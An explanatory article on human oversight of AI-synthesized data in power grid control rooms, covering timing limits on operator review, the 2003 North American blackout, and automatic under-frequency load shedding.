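# Human oversight of AI in power system operations, and whether operators can review AI-synthesized data before decisions are made

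## How a power grid is operated and where AI enters

Human oversight of AI in power system operations means that people monitor the AI systems in a grid control room and correct or overrule them when their output is wrong. Most of these systems produce AI-synthesized data, which is information that a model has estimated, predicted, selected or summarized rather than measured directly. For example, they estimate how much electricity customers will use tomorrow, pick out the alarms that matter, or propose a change that would relieve an overloaded line. Operators, who monitor the grid from the control room and order changes to it, act on this data. Their review is meaningful only when they have the time, independent evidence, competence and authority to reject the AI's output, and an alternative to fall back on.

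### What operators do

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. The frequency of the alternating current (60 Hz in North America, 50 Hz in Europe) falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Power spreads over the lines according to the laws of physics, regardless of sales contracts, so a change in one place alters flows in many others. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags. Operators keep frequency, voltages and flows within limits, and restore supply if it is lost.

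Most of this work is routine. Jay Giri estimates in *Real-Time Grid Management* (2023) that 90 percent of the time is uneventful. In a typical control center, one operator watches the transmission lines while others talk to power stations, coordinate switching with the local distribution networks, or arrange power exchanges with neighboring grids. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, also employs meteorologists and reliability engineers in its control center, according to *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024). Planned outages fill much of a shift, because before a crew can repair a line, an operator must study how the grid will look without it and then switch it off. Operators also do logging and reporting manually, which takes up attention without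 making anyone better informed about the grid, according to *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022).

In an emergency, the operator sets aside routine work to find and correct the problem. The problem is usually local. For example, a line may trip, shifting its power onto the lines around it. The operator can switch equipment remotely, ask a power station to raise or lower its output, or, as a last resort, disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid (load shedding). A system-wide emergency involves everyone in the building. Operators agree on a joint plan with neighboring grid companies, and the engineers who normally run the training simulator use it to work out corrective plans.

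Marot and colleagues use Jens Rasmussen's "decision ladder" to describe how an operator thinks through such an event. The operator notices an alert, gathers information, diagnoses the state of the grid, weighs options and their consequences, settles on a goal, plans the steps and carries them out. Experienced operators can go straight from a familiar alarm to familiar switching, but an unfamiliar event requires the steps at the top of the ladder, which are slow and demanding. An AI that recommends actions is attractive because it enters near the top and takes over this slow work. However, doing that work is also how an operator would have found out whether the recommended action was sound. Rasmussen's original ladder had no review step before execution, so Marot and colleagues add one for cases where time remains.

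### From sensor to screen

Instruments in substations measure voltages, power flows and frequency, and record whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) retrieves these readings every 2 to 4 seconds, raises an alarm when a value crosses a limit, and carries the operator's commands back to the equipment. The readings are less reliable than they appear on screen because, according to Giri, they arrive with varying delays, without time stamps and with unknown errors.

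A second program, the state estimator, combines the imperfect readings with a mathematical model of the grid to calculate the most likely voltages and flows. It typically runs every 10 to 30 seconds. The result, which Giri calls a "best guess", covers every substation, including those that SCADA does not measure. An operator may therefore see a voltage that no instrument has recorded. The model also simplifies the grid by treating the three phases of the current as equally loaded and representing only the nearest portions of neighboring grids.

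Contingency analysis uses the state estimate to calculate what would happen if a given line, transformer or generator failed next. It works through a list of possible failures that engineers prepare in advance and ranks them by severity. Operators, who usually have one monitor dedicated to these results, then decide whether any of the failures calls for action now. Because the program has to solve the whole network once for every failure on the list, it runs less often than the state estimator. For illustration, if the state estimator ran every 30 seconds and contingency analysis ran on every fourth cycle, a result could be two minutes old before a new one replaced it.

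Operators worked from calculated data long before AI. The 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States persuaded utilities that each needed an energy management system, the software suite that contains these programs. A rule that operators may act only on direct measurements would remove much of the information they have relied on for decades. The older calculations were tolerable because people can check them in specific ways. Flows and voltages have to obey circuit laws, so a faulty reading tends to conflict with nearby readings, and the state estimator can flag it. Engineers also built the grid model by hand and can trace a strange result back to a wrong input. A neural network trained on past data generally allows neither check.

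Some grids now also have phasor measurement units, which record voltages and currents 30 to 120 times a second with precise time stamps. India began deploying more than 1,800 of them in 2013. Giri points out that monitoring software built on these measurements needs no model of the grid, so the state estimator's errors do not affect it. This gives operators the kind of independent evidence that meaningful review requires, because they can compare a calculated value they doubt with one produced another way.

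### How fast things happen

The literature repeatedly describes two arrangements for human control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Some grid equipment acts too quickly for either arrangement, so people control it only through settings they choose beforehand. The US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2018) notes that local controls act autonomously and that engineers usually coordinate them only during design and installation.

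The table below orders the main functions roughly by speed. Giri is the source for the control-center software. The figures for the faster equipment are less precise. A post on the industry forum Energy Central gives a range of microseconds to milliseconds for protective relaying. That range fits the electrical disturbance itself, but clearing a fault on a transmission line takes longer, usually somewhat less than a tenth of a second, because a breaker needs time to open. Inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid, adjust their output within milliseconds to tenths of a second. *Balancing Generation and Load of Power Control Center*, by the vendor GoHz, gives 30 to 60 seconds for the system to settle through frequency response, in which power stations react to a change in frequency without any central command.

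| Function | Typical timing | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays disconnect faulty equipment | Milliseconds; under about 0.1 s with the breaker | Set rules beforehand |
| Inverter controls adjust current and voltage | Milliseconds to tenths of a second | Set rules beforehand |
| Frequency response steadies the frequency | Starts within seconds, settles in 30–60 s | Set rules beforehand |
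| SCADA updates the measurements | Every 2–4 s | Supervise the data; approve each switching command |
| Automatic generation control corrects output | Every 4–10 s | Supervise and intervene |
| State estimation recalculates the grid's condition | Every 10–30 s | Supervise |
| Contingency analysis tests possible failures | A multiple of the state estimator's cycle | Supervise; approve any action that follows |
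| Dispatch sets the output of power stations | Every 1–10 minutes | Supervise; approve exceptions |
| Day-ahead planning selects tomorrow's power stations | Once a day, hours ahead | Approve |

Practice varies between grid companies. According to lecture notes from the engineering college RCET, automatic generation control repeats every 2 to 6 seconds and dispatch every 5 to 10 minutes, while Giri describes dispatch updates about every minute. In the United States, regional grid companies commonly hold a daily auction to find the cheapest set of generating units for the next day (IEEE Potentials, 2017).

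Automatic generation control is the clearest case of a human on the loop. It calculates how far generation has drifted from demand and sends corrections to power stations without operator approval. Giri describes it as the only closed-loop application in the energy management system, meaning the only one that acts on its own results. The other applications display their results, and a person decides what to do.

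The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) says that disturbances can grow into instability within seconds or tens of seconds, which is too fast for control room operators to respond. Operators may act within a few minutes when the event is fairly familiar and the alarms point to it. In a new situation they may need 15 to 30 minutes to assess and act, especially if they have to shed load. The report cites no measurements for these durations, so they are best read as expert judgment, but they are consistent with the decision ladder, in which operators take longer when a situation is unfamiliar. When a disturbance develops too quickly for operators to respond, automatic protection schemes disconnect lines, generators or customers by preset rules.

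Grid companies can choose whether to automate tasks that are neither very fast nor very slow, and they have been choosing to automate. Marot and colleagues think that asking an operator to confirm actions should keep the operator better informed about the grid. They would still let designers omit confirmation where a fast response is necessary or where an automated process keeps producing the expected outcome. The second exception is riskier than it looks, because a long run of good results is evidence only about the conditions in which the process ran, and the events that most need a person fall outside those conditions.

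### Where AI is already in use

Forecasting came first. Neural networks that predict demand a short time ahead were among the earliest uses of machine learning in power systems, according to the overview *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*. Operators once forecast demand by hand. Now, Marot and colleagues report, automated forecasts of demand and renewable output feed the dispatch of power stations. Wind and solar forecasts convert a weather prediction into expected megawatts, and operators subtract them from expected demand to find the net load, the part that other sources have to supply:

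net load = demand − wind − solar

Suppose the forecast for tomorrow evening is 50,000 MW of demand, 12,000 MW of wind and 8,000 MW of solar, which leaves a net load of 30,000 MW. If wind comes in 20 percent below forecast, the grid is 2,400 MW short, or 8 percent of the net load the operators prepared for.

A demand forecast is AI-synthesized data in the full sense, though it may look like another reading on the screen. Operators have to act on it before any measurement can confirm or refute it. For example, if a power station takes eight hours to start, they must order it to start eight hours before they need its power. At that point, they can review the forecast only indirectly, by comparing it with one from another model, asking the meteorologist, or checking how far off the same model has been over the past few hours.

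The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load, combines several models to produce a single forecast. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that forecast how much energy the batteries on the Texas grid will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The tools update every hour, forecasting two hours ahead in 5-minute steps and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Seven kinds of machine-learning model each produce a forecast, and an ensemble averages them. ERCOT adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather conditions. The average is usually steadier than the individual forecasts, but on its own it doesn't show how widely they disagree, and wide disagreement would be a good reason for an operator to hold more power in reserve.

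Forecasting models also lose accuracy when the relations they learned from past years change, such as how demand varies with temperature and weekday. PJM saw an abrupt case in the spring of 2020, when pandemic restrictions cut its weekday peak load by 10.4 percent on average. Walter and colleagues regard gradual decline as harder to handle, because it is less obvious when to retrain the model or switch to a backup. Someone therefore has to monitor the model's accuracy. PJM built a machine-learning forecast of its power exchanges with neighboring grids that did very well in tests on some of the connections, but abandoned the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model.

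AI is much less widely deployed outside forecasting, and much of the published material describes plans. In 2025, ERCOT was developing a tool to detect errors in the data used in its market dispatch, after finding that some errors had gone unnoticed for more than six months. The document describing this tool lists ERCOT's uses of large language models for real-time decision support, including advice on load shedding, as potential applications. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do, and identifies incomplete and inconsistent data as the first obstacle to address.

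PJM's experiments suggest what an operator might one day have to approve. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers as a precaution against cascading failures. PJM's procedures suit a single failure that overloads a single piece of equipment, but that day there were 16 transmission outages and 10 contingencies, with several limits at risk at once. Researchers later tested a method that calculates how much load to shed to relieve all the limits jointly and uses a clustering algorithm to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. The tests went well, but PJM concluded in an internal discussion that an operator would have to verify the plan before sending it to any utility. That leaves open how an operator under pressure would check a plan for a problem too complex for the existing tools.

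### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) starts from the claim that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and derives four conditions that an overseer must meet: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes these more plainly as the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize and reduce risks, control over one's own actions (not being tired or drunk, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. These conditions apply well to power grids, though neither paper is about them.

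To have causal power in a control room, an operator must be able to block or reverse the AI's action through a SCADA link that works even when the AI does not. The operator also needs the authority to depart from the AI's recommendation, and one who needs a manager's consent lacks causal power while waiting for it. Finally, the operator needs another way to relieve an overloaded line, since refusing the recommendation leaves the line overloaded.

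The operator needs raw measurements and calculations that do not come from the AI under review, and the training to interpret them, to have epistemic access. An explanation generated by the same model is weaker evidence because it can share the model's error. Too much information can also impede access. Marot and colleagues describe operators who are swamped by superfluous alarms and have to connect information from separate applications on many screens themselves. A tool that filters this information may improve access, provided the operator can still reach what it left out.

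Operators need self-control in the twelfth hour of a night shift and in the first minutes of an emergency, when several people want an answer at once. Staffing and shift length affect their self-control more than software does.

Fitting intentions can erode even among grid operators, whose job is to keep the lights on, though this may seem the easiest condition to meet. If a grid company counts rejected recommendations as delays, or if the AI has been right four hundred times in a row, an operator can come to see the task as clearing a queue. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice or miss what it omits despite contrary evidence, adds to this risk. Faas and colleagues observed a mild form of the problem when they asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or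 under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this both ineffective and frustrating. These were small workshops on a task far from grid operation, but reviewers in control rooms also often have too many items and too little time.

### The time test

An operator can meet all four conditions in the afternoon lull and fail them ten minutes into a storm, because each depends on how much time there is. A simple test makes this explicit. Review before a decision is possible only if

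time to notice + time to understand + time to verify + time to act < time before harm

In this example, a line is carrying more than its normal limit and can do so for 15 minutes before it is likely to sag or suffer damage. An AI recommends that a power station reduce its output by 50 MW. The durations below are illustrative assumptions. Acting takes 5 minutes because the station can change its output by 10 MW a minute.

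| Step (illustrative minutes) | Approve the recommendation | Reject it and work out another action | Reject it and use a prepared fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the overload | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Understand the cause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Verify the recommendation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Find an alternative | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Act | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **13** | **18** | **14** |

Approving the recommendation leaves 2 minutes before the deadline. Rejecting it overruns the deadline by 3 minutes unless someone has prepared a fallback. In the middle column, the operator has reviewed the recommendation and found it wrong, but cannot reject it without missing the deadline. A control room that tests only the case where the AI is right will therefore overestimate how much oversight it has. The total time, including the time needed for an alternative, must fit within the limit.

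The easiest way to save time is to skip verification, which cuts the first column to 9 minutes but makes the review a formality. Starting earlier is better. Contingency analysis can reveal the overload before the failure that would cause it, so the operator can check a remedy while the line is still within its limit. Unfamiliar events remain difficult, because the National Research Council allows 15 to 30 minutes for a new situation, and even 15 minutes would use up the whole time limit. If a disturbance becomes unstable in ten seconds, no realistic set of durations passes the test, so people have to do their review when they choose the settings, perhaps months earlier.

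## Operator oversight in the August 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. It interrupted 61,800 MW of load, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. AI played no part in it, but the case is relevant because operators in Ohio worked for almost an hour and a half with an alarm system that had stopped without alerting them, while callers told them things their screens did not show. The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States* (2004), which draws on telephone transcripts, equipment recordings and simulations.

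The blackout began on the grid of FirstEnergy, a utility that served Cleveland and Akron. As FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored a wider region and was supposed to warn the utility of danger. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighboring grid, with PJM as its coordinator.

### The state estimator at MISO

MISO's state estimator was the first tool to fail. Each measurement that enters a state estimator has a typical error, which engineers express as a standard deviation, σ. For any set of voltages, the grid model, which includes which lines are in service, gives the reading that each instrument ought to show. The program looks for the voltages whose calculated readings come closest to the actual ones. It uses weighted least squares, which means that it minimizes

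J = Σ [(measured value − calculated value) / σ]²

Dividing by σ gives accurate instruments more weight than poor ones. The differences that remain at the best fit are the residuals. If the model is right and the instruments have only their ordinary errors, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. The bad-data test compares J with a threshold that it would exceed by chance only 1 percent of the time. A J above the threshold suggests that a reading or the model is wrong.

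Suppose a line loses no power on the way, so that the same amount enters at one end and leaves at the other. The instruments at the two ends report 100 MW and 90 MW, each with a standard deviation of 2 MW. They count equally, so the estimate is 95 MW and the residuals are +5 and −5:

J = (5/2)² + (−5/2)² = 12.5

Two measurements and one unknown leave one degree of freedom, for which the 99 percent threshold is 6.63. The data fail the test by a wide margin, since properly working instruments would produce a J this large only about 4 times in 10,000. But 95 MW is an ordinary flow for a line, so an operator who sees the number without the test result has no reason to doubt it.

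The two residuals are equal in size, so the test can't show which instrument is faulty. A third instrument on the same line would help. If it read 99 MW with the same standard deviation, the estimate would be 96.3 MW and J would be 15.2, above the threshold of 9.21 for two degrees of freedom. The 90 MW reading would have the largest residual. Removing that reading would change the estimate to 99.5 MW and reduce J to 0.125.

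The test checks whether readings agree with each other and with the model, but it doesn't check whether they are recent. If both instruments froze while the line carried 95 MW, J would be zero and would stay zero after the line tripped.

At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch because its model still included a line that had gone out of service. An analyst corrected the error and had a good state estimate by 13:00 and a contingency analysis by 13:07. While troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

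MISO staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again, this time because its model still showed the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio in service. The line had tripped at 14:02 after touching a tree. When an engineer suggested at 15:09 that this line was the problem, a MISO operator wrongly told him that it was working. The engineer kept trying until about 15:29, when the operator called PJM to check. MISO had a contingency analysis again at 15:41, and its tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04.

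The Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant effect on the flows in FirstEnergy's grid and mattered only because its missing status disabled the estimator. The large mismatch at 12:15 alerted the analyst, but between 13:07 and 14:40 the estimator was not running, so it produced no bad result to alert anyone.

### FirstEnergy's alarms stop

FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until the program's buffers overflowed. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. The rest of the control-room software generally kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to AEP, MISO and PJM.

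At 14:41, the server that ran the alarm program failed. Its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value.

Both server failures triggered automatic pages to the information technology (IT) staff, who didn't tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and FirstEnergy says the IT staff learned of the problem only at 15:42, when an operator told them. They then discussed a full system restart with the control room. The operators decided against it because the grid was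 already precarious and they would have had even fewer functions during the restart.

FirstEnergy also had a state estimator, which ran every 30 minutes, and a contingency analysis program. The program had had problems running automatically since 1995, so staff ran it manually when they had questions about the state of the grid. Nobody consulted it that afternoon. Because the alarm system was silent, staff had no reason to suspect a problem, so a program they used only when in doubt offered little protection.

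### Line losses and telephone calls

According to the investigators' simulations, the grid at 15:05 could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next 36 minutes, three of the 345-kV lines that carried power toward Cleveland tripped. All three touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and none was carrying more than its emergency rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, including the lower-voltage 138-kV lines.

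| Time | Event on the grid | Information that reached FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | Star-South Canton line trips and reconnects | AEP calls at 14:32; the operator has no alarm and sees no problem |
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rating | No alarm; AEP calls at 15:19 to confirm the 14:27 trip |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper line trips at 88% of its rating | From 15:35, power stations report voltage spikes; MISO calls at 15:36 about a possible overload |
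| 15:39 | The first of sixteen 138-kV lines begins to fail | Customers report problems |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton line trips for good at 93% of its emergency rating | An operator reports the computer problem at 15:42; AEP calls at 15:45 |
| 15:46–15:56 | More 138-kV lines trip | The Perry nuclear plant warns that it may disconnect; PJM reports an overload on the Sammis-Star line |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star line trips | The cascade begins |

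MISO did not discover the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line until it reviewed its logs that evening. It had received a signal when the line's breakers opened, but its display showed a change in breaker status without identifying the line. An operator had to look up which line the breaker belonged to.

### Operators did not know that their information was out of date

FirstEnergy's operators received their last alarm at 14:14 and went on treating the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. The first evidence that anyone in the control room recognized the computer problem is a call to IT staff at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, in which an operator said, "I think we've got something seriously sick." NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, puts the delay at more than 90 minutes in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

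One operator recorded the 14:14 loss of alarms in his log, but he may have written the entry later, and investigators found no sign that he told his colleagues. Staff had seen alarms fail before, and one told investigators that the August 14 failure had not surprised him. FirstEnergy therefore knew that its alarms could fail, but it had no procedure for telling operators about the condition of their tools.

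### Operators discounted independent evidence

AEP had its own instruments at the other end of the Star-South Canton line, which a fault in FirstEnergy's alarm program could not have affected. When AEP first called, FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm and did not pursue the report. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its substation, and he repeated that he had seen no trouble. FirstEnergy's own system could still have shown him the breaker positions, but an operator checked the reports against them only after AEP reported that the line had locked out.

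This fits the definition of automation bias and is a separate failure from not knowing that the alarms had stopped. AEP's report was specific enough that an operator who still trusted the alarms could have checked the breakers. A warning light for the alarm program would not have helped anyone decide which callers to believe.

The calls were less clear at the time than they are in hindsight. At 15:20, AEP decided to treat some of its own substation data as a "fluke" and looked for another explanation. A tree-trimming crew reported a fault on the wrong line, and FirstEnergy's operator could see power flowing on that line. PJM and MISO had conflicting figures for the flow on the Sammis-Star line. FirstEnergy also used an emergency limit of 1,310 MVA (a unit close to the megawatt) for Sammis-Star, while AEP, PJM and MISO used 1,076 MVA. The same flow could therefore exceed PJM's limit but not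 FirstEnergy's, which may help explain why FirstEnergy could not confirm the overload that PJM reported at 15:56.

Several ambiguous calls are stronger evidence if one person hears them all, but operators at FirstEnergy rarely shared them. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the transmission operators, they kept separate handwritten logs, and there was no large map board on which a missing line might have stood out. The operators had learned the job through daily experience, with no simulator training for emergencies. Those who began to suspect trouble thought it was on someone else's grid.

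### The hour before the cascade

People could have acted in the 60 minutes between the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line and the loss of the Sammis-Star line. NERC's policy gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes after the first loss to return the grid to a state in which it could survive another failure. The next line tripped after 26 minutes, so even an operator who noticed the first loss at once would have had to work quickly.

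Load shedding was the most promising remedy. The task force calculated that if FirstEnergy had disconnected 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped, it could have averted the blackout. That is about an eighth of the 12,080 MW that FirstEnergy was serving at 15:00. The investigators also tested cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW before 15:41. These might not have saved the Star-South Canton line, which was about to hit a tree again, but the modeling indicated that early load shedding would have kept Sammis-Star in service with a smaller cut than was needed later.

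FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to shed load but limited practical means of doing so. Few of the breakers that could disconnect customers were under remote control, and the company's plan relied on sending people out to switch them. The company had designed that plan to rotate outages among customers during energy shortages, not to relieve overloaded lines. By the time an operator recognized the computer problem at 15:42, 36 of the time test's 60 minutes had passed. It is doubtful that the control room could have shed the required 1,500 MW in the remaining 24 minutes.

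AEP and PJM noticed the overload on the Star-South Canton line. At 15:35, AEP asked PJM to cut 350 MW of scheduled power sales, a procedure that usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so operators reasonably tried to confirm why this one was so large. The line tripped while they were still discussing it. The cut would have been too slow to prevent this, and later analysis showed that it would have done little anyway, because most of the power on the line was serving local customers.

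### The final minutes

The Sammis-Star line tripped because a protective relay responded to high current and low voltage as if there were a distant short circuit. The relay operated as engineers had set it, and similar relays then disconnected other lines. The grid stayed fairly steady for about three minutes before lines and power stations began to disconnect in rapid succession. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

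The task force concludes that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started. Its report is less consistent about automatic equipment. One passage rules out automatic intervention after 16:05:57, but another suggests that automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, which FirstEnergy did not have, might have worked as late as 16:09:06.

The speed of the cascade also depended on earlier human choices about how quickly relays reacted to overloads. With slower relays, the lines might have carried the extra power until they sagged into something. One overloaded 138-kV line had lasted 20 minutes. The investigators thought slower relays might have left between 15 minutes and an hour for someone to recognize the problem and shed load.

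### Reforms and later failures

Reliability standards were voluntary in 2003, and the task force called for mandatory rules with substantial penalties. Congress provided for them in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, NERC submits its standards, including those on event reporting and the loss of control center functions, to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for approval.

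In February 2004, NERC required at least five days a year of emergency training and drills, with realistic simulations, for everyone responsible for real-time operation. The task force also wanted operators and IT staff to learn to recognize abnormal behavior in automated systems, and recommended that independent experts test control-room software every year.

Investigators struggled to reconstruct the blackout from recorders whose clocks did not match, so the task force recommended recorders synchronized by GPS. These help mainly after an event, while phasor measurement units also help operators in real time. Some regions were still testing phasor units in 2004, and federal stimulus money from 2009 helped pay for many more across the United States.

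Control-room software still fails. NERC's *EMS Special Assessment March 2021* (2021) cites an analysis of 521 failures in energy management systems that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee reliability, describes a review of 107 new and past outages in its *Newsletter Issue 2 Mar Apr 2018* (2018). Some were complete losses of monitoring and control, while others affected only state estimation, contingency analysis or a data link. Companies typically notify ReliabilityFirst when they lose these functions for more than 30 minutes.

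These counts don't show whether the reforms worked, because there is no comparable count from before 2003 and better reporting raises the total. They also omit failures that nobody noticed, the kind that mattered most at FirstEnergy. Still, hundreds of reported failures without a repeat of the 2003 blackout suggest companies usually cope with losing these tools.

Some recent failures produced wrong output while the software kept running. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a 2023 case in which a routine model update contained a translation error, and automatic generation control then sent invalid instructions to power stations. In another case that year, an incomplete switchover between firewalls caused intermittent data losses and poor-quality data in the control room. Operators may find such intermittent faults harder to spot than a blank screen.

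### Safeguards for an AI-generated display

An AI-generated display would need most of the safeguards that FirstEnergy lacked in 2003, starting with an indication of how old its data is. Each estimate or summary should show the time of its oldest important input, and the display should change visibly when that input is too old. Showing only when the AI last produced an answer would be misleading, since a model can write a new summary from measurements that have stopped updating.

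The grid company also needs a monitor that does not share the AI's software or servers, because FirstEnergy's backup server failed too after it took over the stalled program. The monitor should check that alarms are coming out as well as that the programs are running. The diagnostics at 15:08 confirmed that programs were running but did not detect that no alarms were coming out. The monitor could, for example, send an artificial alarm through the system every few minutes, marked so that nobody mistakes it for a real event, and check that it reaches the operator's screen.

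Consistency tests are harder to apply to AI. If an AI estimates voltages or flows, engineers can compare its output with measurements and calculate residuals, as a state estimator does. The display should then show any failed test beside the number. A forecast cannot be compared with measurements in advance, and a written summary of alarms has no residuals, so an operator has to compare the summary with the alarms. MISO's estimator failed to solve when its model was wrong, but an ordinary neural network returns an answer for almost any input. Its designers therefore have to add a check that makes it withhold an answer.

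Operators also need a way to work without the AI. After 2014, FERC and NERC studied how companies would restore the grid if they lost SCADA or their energy management systems, according to BIC Magazine's *FERC NERC issue report on grid restoration absent SCADA EMS*. A company that adopts an AI display could likewise prepare to lose it by giving operators direct access to measurements and requiring someone to check the breakers when a neighbor's report conflicts with the display. Training drills should include a display that stops updating without warning while a neighboring control room calls to report a lost line.

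## Automatic protection and disturbances too fast for operators

A large grid failure can be under way before the next SCADA reading reaches the control room, so operators cannot approve the first response.

### How fast frequency falls

The heavy turbines and generators in power stations store kinetic energy as they rotate. Engineers describe this energy with the inertia constant H, which is the energy stored at normal speed divided by the system's rated power. If H is 4 seconds, the machines store enough energy to supply the system's full rated output for 4 seconds.

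When generation falls short of demand, the machines make up the difference from their own rotation and slow down. Let S be the rated power, f0 the normal frequency and ΔP the deficit as a fraction of S. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so at frequency f the stored energy is

E = H × S × (f / f0)²

The machines lose energy at the rate ΔP × S. While f is still close to f0, this means that

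2 × H × S × (rate of frequency fall) / f0 = ΔP × S

S cancels, which leaves

initial rate of frequency fall = f0 × ΔP / (2H)

For a 10 percent deficit with H = 4 s on a 60 Hz grid, the frequency falls at 60 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.75 Hz per second. It reaches 59.5 Hz, a common threshold for disconnecting customers in North America, after 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 seconds. The actual fall is slower because governors, the controllers that regulate turbines, start to raise output, and many motors draw less power as the frequency drops (load damping). Even if these effects doubled the time to 1.3 seconds, the operator might still be looking at a SCADA reading from before the failure.

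Solar panels and batteries connect through inverters and have no rotating mass. If they displaced enough rotating machines to halve H to 2 s, the same deficit would bring the frequency to 59.5 Hz in a third of a second. With a deficit of only 1 percent and H = 4 s, the drop would take 6.7 seconds, which is enough for governors to respond but hardly enough for an operator to read an alarm and find its cause.

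### Load shedding by preset rules

Under-frequency load shedding disconnects customers in blocks when the grid's frequency falls too far. A relay in a substation measures the frequency and opens the breaker of a local circuit if the reading stays below a threshold for a set time. Relays in different places have different thresholds, so a small shortage of generation disconnects only the first block of customers.

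The table below continues the example of the 10 percent deficit. It assumes that relays shed load equal to 5 percent of the system's rating at 59.5 Hz and again at 59.3 Hz, and that the relays and their breakers together take 0.2 seconds each time.

| Time after the failure | Frequency | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 Hz | Frequency begins to fall at 0.75 Hz per second |
| 0.67 s | 59.5 Hz | The first relays detect the threshold |
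| 0.87 s | 59.35 Hz | The first block is off; the fall slows to about 0.375 Hz per second |
| 1.0 s | 59.3 Hz | The second group of relays detects its threshold |
| 1.2 s | About 59.2 Hz | The second block is off; generation matches demand |

The frequency stops falling after 1.2 seconds and stays low until power stations raise their output. Real programs shed load in more stages and smaller blocks, because shedding too much would make the frequency overshoot.

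Load shedding is an old form of bounded autonomy, in which a system may act without approval inside limits that people set beforehand. For an AI system, something other than the AI must also enforce those limits. A load-shedding relay is limited largely by its wiring, which lets it open its own breaker but not switch a transmission line or start a power station.

Under NERC's standard PRC-006, North American planning coordinators, which study the grid of a whole region, set the thresholds, the delays and the share of load in each block. The companies that own the equipment install the relays and choose which circuits to disconnect, usually avoiding hospitals and other critical customers. Under-frequency relays are always armed, so nobody has to switch them on.

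Other automatic protection schemes respond to specific events. For example, if a line carrying power from a group of power stations trips, a scheme may immediately disconnect some of the generators so they don't overload the remaining lines. This would do needless harm when the line is lightly loaded, so operators or software arm the scheme only when the flow is high. The operator then reviews the conditions under which the scheme may act, and can do so without time pressure. For this, the operator needs a display that shows which schemes are armed and what each would disconnect.

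Technicians test a relay by feeding it an artificial signal and checking that it operates at the right frequency after the right delay. A relay can pass this test even if the load-shedding program as a whole is wrong for the grid it protects. Engineers simulate the whole program because a live test would mean causing a national power shortage. PRC-006 requires planning coordinators to reassess the program's design at least every five years and to study events in which load shedding operated.

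Operators take over once the frequency has settled. They identify which customers have lost power, secure enough spare generation, and reconnect circuits gradually so that the returning load does not pull the frequency down again. Operators in Great Britain did this in August 2019, when a frequency event disconnected over 1 million customers for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. The automatic scheme worked as designed, and the rest of the grid stayed in service.

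### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power even though load shedding there also operated as designed. AI control did not cause the blackout. Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and mainland Portugal 5,900 MW, according to the trade site Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid companies, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate. The panel's conclusions appear in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and, at greater length, in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

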